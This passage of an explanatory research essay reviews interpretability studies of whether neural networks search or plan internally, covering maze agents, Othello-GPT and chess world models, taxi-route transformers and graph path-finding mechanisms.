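(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the n steps to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

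These numbers are per-step averages, not success rates. If the probability were 0.647 at every step, the mouse would make ten correct moves in a row only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after some wrong moves. Results also varied widely between squares, with retargeting working best near the route to the top-right corner and worse further away. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese's location.

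They could also make the mouse stop seeking the cheese. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, then removed this difference while the mouse was moving. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. In many mazes, removing the difference was equivalent to hiding the cheese. Adding it had little effect.

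This is good evidence that the network keeps the position of its goal partly separate from whatever turns that position into moves, which a policy with one fixed destination can't do. However, the edits mostly imitate a change that occurred in training, where the cheese moved around within its region. They also don't show whether the network works out a route through the maze or applies local rules that usually lead towards the marked spot. Tests where the route to the target starts by leading away from it would help to separate these possibilities, because a rule like "take the opening nearest the cheese" would fail there.

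More recent work on small networks has the same aim. In a January 2025 interview on AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that he trains game-playing networks to learn how they represent long-term goals and act on them, and that he hopes to look for similar mechanisms in large language models. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines one such network, which plays Sokoban. Researchers have also edited the plans of Sokoban networks and steered language models towards a different planned word, but these edits change an intermediate step or the end point of a plan, not the system's goal.

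### Goals that a network has never had

A network that trains on many goals may just learn a separate policy for each. Suppose it must navigate a fixed map of 100 places, with at most four roads leaving each. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of start and destination, and storing the right first road for each pair takes two bits, so the whole table needs 19,800 bits. The 1.6-million-parameter network from the earlier example could hold more than 2,500 such tables. So even if the network found perfect routes to every destination it trained on, we couldn't infer from this whether it searches.

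A better test holds out some destinations during training. Training routes should often pass through these places, so that the network can learn the roads around them, but never end there. If the network has a separate policy for each goal, it has none for these places. It could still use the policy for a nearby goal, so the most useful held-out destinations are those where the nearest trained goal requires a different first step.

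The researchers who made the maze networks trained 15 of them, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, from one square to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues found that the networks trained on the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. But these networks could collect every reward in training by going to the corner, so they may be able to find routes well without treating the cheese as a goal.

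A harder test uses a new type of goal, such as visiting one place before another or keeping as many pawns as possible. This requires a way to specify the goal to the network. A chess network trained only to win has no input for this, so researchers would have to edit its activations or retrain it. A language model can be given the new goal in its prompt, but its training data may have included many similar goals.

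A new goal by itself also can't rule out a successor representation, so the test should sometimes close a road as well. The network must get the information that the road is closed, but no practice with the detour. The methods should then give different results:

| Method | Held-out goal | Held-out goal and a closed road on the usual route |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per trained goal | fails | fails |
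| Successor representation | works if the old routes passed through the goal | fails |
| Tracing back from the goal | works | works |
| Search that compares routes | works | works |

The last two rows are the same because tracing back also uses a transition model. A map with several open routes of different lengths can help tell them apart. A solver that follows the first path it finds back from the goal will sometimes miss the shortest route, which a solver that compares routes should find.

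## Does an internal model of the board or map show that a model searches?

A system can have an accurate internal model of the board or map without searching. Search does require such a model when the system has to work out the current state for itself. A system planning a detour has to keep track of where it is and which roads lead on from there, and a network that receives a list of chess moves instead of a diagram of the board has to reconstruct the present position before it can generate future ones. But a person can follow a chess game blindfold, name the piece on every square, and still choose moves by rules of thumb. The four requirements for runtime search all concern future states, so even a perfect record of the present doesn't meet any of them.

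### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for an internal board comes from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

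Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer, on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so the network can't just be repeating stored games. However, some of the same board positions may have come up in its training games through other openings.

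They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

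*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs by owner instead of colour. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it does badly on colours. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for colours. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors on average.

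The finding extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT thus has an accurate internal model of the board that its predictions depend on, but its training task doesn't require search. The moves in its training games were random, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and finding the legal moves takes only the current board.

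### A board made of local rules

A programmer would keep track of an Othello game by updating the board after each move. A transformer can't easily do this, because information only moves up through its layers. If the network finishes computing the board for move 20 in one of its later layers, the early layers for move 21 can't start from that board. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers for a full game.

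Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 concluded that Othello-GPT probably combines many local rules instead. One neuron in the second layer applies the following rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule is right in a case like this, where the labels are from the viewpoint of the player about to move:

```
            A4      B4      C4      D4
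before      empty   mine    mine    yours
after       yours   yours   yours   yours
```

But the neuron only checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied. If D4 is "mine" and A4 was legal because of a line in another direction, no disc in this row changes owner, and the rule marks all three squares wrongly. Other neurons then have to correct these errors. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the network needs separate rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

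Many such rules can still produce an accurate board. If each rule is right about a square 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of 15 rules is right 95% of the time, and a majority vote of 51 is right more than 99% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the network's rules aren't independent and don't count equally. But it fits the observation that the network's record of a square often changes back and forth in the early layers before settling.

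The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that can make a move legal, and neurons in three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also uses a compact general method. Nanda and colleagues had found that in the second half of a game, the right moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut is plausible because most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it probably uses both the shortcut and the board.

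The edits work however the network computes the board, so the local rules don't show that the board is an illusion. But the rules show that a network can compute a world model using only heuristics. If heuristics can produce the board, they might also produce a move from it.

### Chess from game records

Planning can help a network predict moves in human chess games, but not in randomly played ones. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the text of 16 million human Lichess games, one character at a time. The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level, rated about 1300. A linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for an untrained network.

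Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the internal board, without changing the text of the game. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board missing that piece, mostly because the network moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The network's choice of move therefore depends on its internal board, but this would be true whether it compared future positions or matched patterns in the current one.

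The network also estimates how strong the players are, which helps it predict their moves. Karvonen found a direction in its activations that separates strong players from weak ones. Adding this direction while the network played raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that the random moves looked like weak play, so the network continued as a weak player would. This possibility complicates tests on altered positions, because a network trained to imitate people may play badly on a strange board by predicting bad moves, even if it could find better ones.

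### Testing a map by its continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can have a very inaccurate world model even when its next step is almost always legal. The paper's tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with finitely many states. In the simplest such machine for a given set of legal sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

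They illustrate the problem with a simplified Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose the columns are three discs high. The moves "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same board, so the same continuations are legal after both. The moves "1, 1" and "1, 2" lead to different boards, but all seven columns are still open on both, so the legal next moves are the same. The difference shows up only over two moves, because two more discs fit in column 1 after "1, 2" but not after "1, 1". If the columns were 1,000 high, a model that ignored the board and chose a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

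This leads to two kinds of test. The *compression* test checks that the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the continuations the model allows after each. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. The random model passes the compression test because it allows everything after every history, but its recall is zero.

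Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points from taxi records and generated the routes themselves. One set contained the shortest routes, another the routes that were shortest when street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third random routes.

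| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location correctly read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination but failed all three new measures. However, the compression scores may make the maps look worse than they are. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted the pair as a failure if any continuation was allowed after only one of the two histories. If each continuation had a 2.3% chance of failing, half of the pairs would fail, which would give the 0.50 in the last row.

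They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each model's directions. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. The resulting maps had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes, the map stayed much closer to the real Manhattan, so the models' errors aren't just occasional random mistakes.

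Detours had a large effect. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let it carry on:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of routes that long would include at least one, and 31% of the model's routes failed. One unexpected turn was therefore usually enough to make this model fail. A system that searched an accurate map from its current location would have found another route. The model may have learned which turns belong to a shortest route without learning what to do off that route.

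The same tests showed a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.65 and 0.27 on the distinction measures, and it too failed after a few moves were replaced. So in both domains, training on random data produced a more coherent world model than training on data from people or programs pursuing a goal. The random datasets were also far larger, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a model's skill at reaching goals is a poor guide to the quality of its map, and a good map doesn't imply that the training required planning.

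### A wrong map or a lost driver?

Later work suggests that the taxi results depend partly on the models' design and training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers, compared with 12 in the smaller original model, and found that adding depth helped a lot but adding width hardly did. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and more successful detours when a model learns to predict several turns at once, though it tested only a 1% chance of a detour at each turn.

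*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) traces much of the failure on both tests to poor localization, meaning the model loses track of where it is on unusual rides. In one experiment, the researchers kept the same pairs of histories but moved the destination farther away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the activations after both histories gave the correct shared intersection in 99.8% of conditions. The model had therefore represented both histories as leading to the same place, and went wrong later in the ride. A low compression score can reflect later mistakes as well as a failure to merge the histories.

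A fix for the localization failures raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of successful rides in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so localization is probably only part of the explanation. Localization failures matter when testing for search because a model that searches from the wrong intersection can give directions as bad as one that doesn't search.

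### What a network builds on when it learns something new

Another way to test a world model is to see whether the network uses it for a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an *inductive-bias probe*, which fine-tunes the network on a small dataset and examines how the network extrapolates. An ordinary probe reads the network's activations instead.

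One of their examples is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1 and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, check its predictions for others, and repeat this with many labellings. If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, its predictions for R and RRL should always match, and those for sequences with different endpoints should often differ. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart, where 1 is perfect. On the same two measures, with Othello boards instead of positions, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game gave no advantage.

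Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the law.

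When they fine-tuned the Othello networks to output the whole board, many of the boards were wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks apparently recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which is all that their training rewards.

This result is hard to reconcile with the successful edits of Othello-GPT, but the two kinds of experiment measure different things. A network can use an internal board to predict legal moves without using it to assign arbitrary new labels. For example, if it stores the 64 squares separately, it will tend to give similar boards the same label, so it will score badly at telling them apart even if it represents every square correctly. That doesn't explain the low score for treating identical boards alike. The networks may also have been less well trained, since their top predictions were legal only about 90%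 of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original Othello-GPT.

### From a map to a route

A maze map shows which step leads where, so it is closer to a transition model than a record of an Othello board is. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues redirected received the maze as a picture. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues instead gave 6-layer transformers a shuffled list of connections between cells, much like the edge list of a star graph, followed by the start and the target. The transformers wrote out the path one cell at a time, and the two best solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

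In the first layer, some attention heads collect the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. To see how the networks store these connections, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. One transformer had a separate feature for each connection, while the other combined a feature for the connection with a general one for the semicolon, which may be why earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes had failed.

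Switching a feature on or off could make a transformer write a path for a different maze from the one in its input. Adding connections this way worked better than removing them. The transformers could handle more connections than they were trained on when the researchers added the extra ones by switching on features, but they failed when the same connections were listed in a longer input. Their difficulty with larger mazes may therefore come partly from reading the list of connections rather than from using the internal map.

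These edits show that the path depends on the map, but not how the network computes the path from the map. It could trace back from the target, follow several branches, or apply local rules to the connections around each cell. The coherence of a map also doesn't show whether a model searches. A route planner that ran A* on the reconstructed map of Manhattan would be searching, even though some streets on that map don't exist. Othello-GPT represents the board almost perfectly, but its task doesn't require search.

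A more informative test would be to change a connection far from the start and check whether the network's first step changes. If it does, the network must have used a distant part of the map before moving. If the network reacts only when it reaches the changed connection, it may be using the map one cell at a time. In chess, the rules fix how the pieces move, so researchers have looked for the corresponding evidence in Leela's internal records of future moves.

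## What procedure do small transformers use to find a path?

The edits to the maze-solving transformers did not show how a network uses its map to find a route. Researchers have worked out much of the procedure for smaller networks and simpler puzzles. The procedures they found range from look-ahead along a single path to a lookup in two stored tables.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The network receives a list of edges, a goal node that has no children, and the root, and it writes out the path from root to goal. It got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. A lookup table can't explain this, because the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible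 trees and the network trained on only 150,000.

A node in a tree can have several children but only one parent, so the simplest way to find the path is to start at the goal and climb. The network does this, as we can see in a small tree with root 9 and goal 11:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 11
9 → 7 → 8
```

In the first layer, an attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of 11 now also holds 13. The head also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network makes its prediction. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node reached so far and adds the start of that edge:

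| Layer | Edge found | Chain at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 11 |
| 2 | 13→11 | 13→11 |
| 3 | 5→13 | 5→13→11 |
| 4 | 1→5 | 1→5→13→11 |
| 5 | 9→1 | 9→1→5→13→11 |

The chain has reached the root, so the sixth layer doesn't need to climb, and the network outputs 1. For the next step it makes a new pass and climbs from 11 again. Since the first layer only prepares the edges, six layers can climb at most five edges.

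The main evidence comes from *causal scrubbing*, a form of activation patching that swaps activations only between inputs where, according to the researchers' hypothesis, the swap should make no difference. Here the hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the example, layer 3 writes 5, so its output should be interchangeable with the output from any other tree in which 5 is two edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues measured how much performance survived such swaps as

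(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where each L is the average prediction error of the network with swaps, of random guessing, or of the intact network. A value of 1 means that the swaps did no damage, and 0 means that they reduced the network to guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the value was close to 1. This rules out the possibility that the middle layers already carry the finished answer, because the other tree often has a different first step and the swap would then have spoiled the prediction.

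### Goals that are too far to reach by climbing

In one of the paper's examples, the goal 11 is nine edges from the root 9:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

Climbing five edges from 11 leads only to 15, which isn't far enough to show whether the first step is 1 or 7. The network gets further by climbing from other nodes at the same time. It stores these extra chains at positions whose tokens it doesn't need, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. After layer 4, the last position can hold 6→12→10→11. A register that started from 6 would hold 13→15→0→6, and one that started from 13 would hold 9→1→5→13. The network then takes two more layers to join the three chains into the full path.

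The registers come before the goal in the input, so their starting nodes can't depend on the goal. Each register tends to start from a particular node. The one at position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless 6 has no children or hasn't appeared in the list yet. Whether the chains overlap usefully is therefore partly luck. When the researchers replaced the registers' contents with those from another tree, the predictions didn't change for goals up to four edges away and barely changed at five, but they changed a lot beyond that.

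The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. A node without children can't lead to a distant goal, so the heuristic excludes some wrong steps without using the goal. It often works on long paths, because a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches. It doesn't help in the nine-edge example, since nodes 1 and 7 both have children. The network therefore relies on look-ahead when the goal is near and partly on the heuristic when the goal is far away.

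The task was easier in some respects than finding a path in ordinary text. Each node had one token for starting an edge and another for ending one, which simplifies matching. The network trained on shuffled lists, but the researchers analysed only lists that run from the bottom of the tree to the top. Trees also require very little search because, as *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* points out, there is at most one path between two nodes, so a solver that climbs from the goal never has to choose. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn this task if it writes out the climb from the goal and then reverses it.

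### Sets of reachable nodes

Climbing becomes harder when a node can have several parents, because some of them may not lie on any route from the start. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on loop-free graphs of this kind. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on any path to the goal. They define a puzzle's look-ahead as the length of the right path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a solver can also find the answer by ruling out wrong branches.

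When they drew graphs at random, the look-ahead was usually one or two steps, and more than six was extremely unlikely. A network trained on such graphs did badly at five steps, even though some of its training graphs needed that many. They therefore built graphs with a chosen look-ahead by drawing a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and adding wrong branches at least as long. In such a graph, the start is the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one, which a network could exploit. So they added a chain leading into the start, attached extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each, and shuffled the labels.

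A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these graphs, each with up to 41 nodes, learned to solve new puzzles almost perfectly for look-aheads up to 20, the largest that fit in its input. It also did well on the random graphs and on star graphs. A network trained on look-aheads up to 12 could also solve puzzles with look-aheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

Climbing one edge per layer can't reach 20 steps in six layers. Saparov and colleagues propose that the network keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph and enlarges all the sets at once. In each layer, a node copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. Take a chain of eight nodes, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8:

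| After layer | Set of node 1 | Set of node 2 | Set of node 3 | Set of node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

The first layer reads the edges. Node 1 then copies node 2's set in layer 2, node 3's set in layer 3, and node 5's set in layer 4. Node 1's reach grows from one step to two, then four, and would grow to eight if the chain were longer. Connecting nodes 1 and 8 by climbing one edge per layer would take eight layers. Six layers could in principle cover 32 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that the reach can triple with each layer in a simplified transformer, because one layer can join three paths end to end.

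To see whether the trained networks use this procedure, the researchers traced how information flowed through them on 2,000 puzzles. They changed attention weights one at a time to find the ones that affected the answer or an important later step. They then replaced each node label in the input with an unused one to see which nodes each of these attention steps depended on. Finally, they checked whether the steps formed an unbroken series of merges that led to the final prediction and included every node on the correct path. They found such a series for almost all the puzzles in networks trained on the specially built graphs, but found none in an untrained network.

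Many of the merges didn't combine the largest sets available. The training puzzles never required the maximum reach, so training didn't push the network to learn it. This may be why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed beyond 14.

This is good evidence that the networks merge paths, but it's less clear how they handle wrong branches. The check required merges to cover only the nodes on the right path, and the researchers discarded attention steps that didn't fit the procedure. They acknowledge that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some puzzles. A direct test would add the goal to a wrong neighbour's set and check whether the network then chooses that neighbour.

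Larger graphs made the procedure much harder to learn. Among eight-layer networks trained from 14 sets of random starting weights, the share that learned the task fell to almost zero as the maximum graph size grew. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks didn't consistently need less training. Networks with three or four layers could learn the task when they were allowed to write out their search, but larger graphs were still difficult.

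Eight layers allow seven doublings, or 128 steps, so a lack of layers can't be the problem. As with the star-graph ceilings, it seems that the models don't learn the procedure during training. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't by itself produce robust search, though they allow that *much* larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny compared with current language models, so I think the question is still open.

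### A map stored as two tables

In the tree and graph puzzles, every input contains a new map. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead studied networks that have to learn one fixed map from example paths. Each training text names a source and a target, then lists a path between them. In the test, the network receives a new source and target and must write a path between them.

An ideal solver could do this with two tables. The adjacency table records which nodes are one step apart, and the reachability table records which nodes can lead to each target. At every step, the solver picks a neighbour of the current node from which the target is reachable. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the probability of moving from node i to node k on the way to target t is

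P(k) = exp(M[i,k] + V[t,k]) / Σₗ exp(M[i,l] + V[t,l])

where M acts as the adjacency table, V acts as the reachability table, and the sum runs over all nodes l. This isn't a full lookup table, because combining M and V can give the right step for a pair that never came up in training.

However, the network learns only part of the reachability table. It records that k leads to t only if k appeared after the source on some training path to t. Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3, 3→4→5 and 1→6, and the test asks for a path from 1 to 5. The correct path is 1→2→3→4→5, but the network has recorded only nodes 4 and 5 as leading to node 5. Suppose also that every recorded entry in either table is 5 and every other entry is 0. At node 3, the correct next node, 4, scores 10 and gets a probability of 99%. At node 1, nodes 2 and 6 score 5 because they are neighbours, and nodes 4 and 5 score 5 because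 they are recorded for the target. Each of the four gets a probability of about 25%, although only node 2 is correct and node 1 has no edge to node 4 or 5.

Training causes this gap. Whenever t is the target, training lowers V[t,k] for every node k that never appears on a path to t in the training data, even if k could reach t by a combination of known paths. Wang and colleagues found that the trained networks stored almost the same values for reachable but unrecorded nodes as for unreachable ones. Accuracy was usually much lower when no neighbour of the source was recorded as leading to the target, even with six layers and six attention heads per layer.

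Wang and colleagues describe the failure to combine paths as a fundamental limitation of current transformer architectures. That seems too broad, since the networks Saparov and colleagues trained do combine paths when each puzzle has a new graph. A more likely cause is that a network trained on a fixed map can minimize its training error by matching the recorded routes, as Wang and colleagues' analysis of the training objective suggests.

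Networks can also store a fixed map in a form that makes distant connections easier to find. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* describes networks that store nodes at positions that reflect the graph's overall shape, and that find paths without training on the intermediate steps. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on sets of disconnected chains. If every edge in a grid leads right or up, comparing two nodes' coordinates is enough to tell whether one can reach the other, but disconnected chains have no such simple layout. For shortest paths, *Spectral Journey* (2025) found a procedure that relies on distances between edges in a learned layout of the graph. A network that uses such distances can succeed on routes it has never seen without computing the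 states along them.

### What theory proves about learning to search

*Depth-first search* follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* shows how a two-layer transformer can do this by writing out each move. One attention head gives a high score to every unvisited child of the current node. Another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network goes back only when no unvisited child remains. The search therefore takes place in the written text, and no single forward pass looks ahead.

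The paper also proves that training can produce this behaviour. The training data consist of one search on one graph shape, repeated with every possible relabelling of the nodes. The proof covers gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and shows that the error on every directed graph with the same number of nodes approaches zero as training continues. For N nodes and training time t, the bound on the error shrinks as t^(−(N−1)/N). With 16 nodes, training ten times as long cuts the bound by a factor of about 8.7. In an experiment on 300 random graphs of that size, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations.

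Deeper networks can check further ahead before each move. The paper constructs a network with k layers, for any k of at least 3, that has a look-ahead of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Two layers read the edges and gather each node's neighbours, k − 3 layers double the reach, and the last layer checks which unvisited children can reach the goal in time. The look-ahead is 2 steps with three layers, 5 with five and 9 with six. In the eight-node chain, where the goal is seven steps from the start, this construction needs six layers.

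The proof about training covers only the two-layer network, with its first layer fixed and its second layer starting from carefully chosen values. The paper claims in its discussion of related work that training can also reach the k-layer construction, but the theorem doesn't show this. The paper lists the fixed first layer and the symmetrical training data as limitations, and notes that large trained models seem to search approximately, with heuristics, instead of checking everything within a fixed distance. The check only establishes whether a child can reach the goal within the limit, so the network may choose a longer route than necessary.

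### Does exploring every path at once count as search?

The table applies the four requirements for runtime search to a single forward pass of each network:

| Network | Future states represented | Answer depends on them | Transition model applied | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues, goal within five edges | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Saparov and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | not established |
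| Wang and colleagues | no | no | no | yes, by stored scores |
| Construction with k layers | yes | yes | yes | yes, by design |

One could object that the merging procedure isn't search because it doesn't select which nodes to explore. It enlarges every node's set, including those of nodes irrelevant to the question, and could do so before the goal is given. The sets also record which nodes are reachable but not in what order, so they can't be used to tell which of two routes is shorter.

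But a procedure can explore many options at once, or explore inefficiently, and still meet the definition of runtime search. If a network works out which nodes each neighbour of the start can lead to, and picks a neighbour that can lead to the goal, it has generated possible futures, evaluated them and compared them. A program that followed all the branches in turn would count as searching, so a network that does the same work in parallel should too.

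Whether the trained networks do this depends on the direction they build their sets in. Saparov and colleagues say that each node may instead store the nodes that can reach it. The goal's set would then contain the right neighbour of the start, and the network could find the answer there without checking the other neighbours. This would be closer to tracing back from the goal, but along many paths at once.

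Parallel exploration is practical in these puzzles because the input lists every state. With 41 nodes, it takes only 41 × 41 = 1,681 bits to record which nodes each one can reach. A chess network can't store every position that might follow from the current one, so if it looks ahead, it has to select which lines to follow.

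## Does a chess network look ahead when it picks a move in one pass?

Ruoss and colleagues renamed their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The new title is safer because "without search" means only that the code around the chess networks runs no tree search. The experiments didn't examine what happens inside the networks.

One experiment does bear on whether the networks look ahead. The researchers point out that a transformer might spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so that more layers would allow a deeper search. They compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers:

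| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The eight-layer network did far better than the four-layer one, and adding more layers barely helped. But a network without look-ahead would also need several layers if it built complicated patterns out of simple ones. The four-layer network also did worse than the two-layer one, so some of the differences probably come from how well each network happened to train.

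### A separate set of activations for each square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of a network of about the same strength, Leela Chess Zero's *policy network*, used without Leela's tree search. The network receives one position and outputs a probability for each legal move in a single forward pass. It is another case of amortized planning, since it learned to reproduce the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela network. A Lichess account that used a slightly smaller policy network and no search reached ratings above 2600.

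Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a set of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves, so they looked for it there.

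The original network takes the last eight positions as input, so every altered position in an experiment would have needed a matching history. To avoid this, they trained the network a little further until it played equally well from the current position alone.

### A knight sacrifice

One of their puzzles shows what the network has to work out. White moves first, and the black king is on h8:

```
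1st move   White   knight to g6, check
2nd move   Black   pawn on h7 takes the knight
3rd move   White   rook from d4 to h4, checkmate
```

The numbering counts both players' moves, so the third move is White's second. Black has no other legal reply to the check. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, which lets the rook attack the king from h4. White's queen stops the king from escaping to g8.

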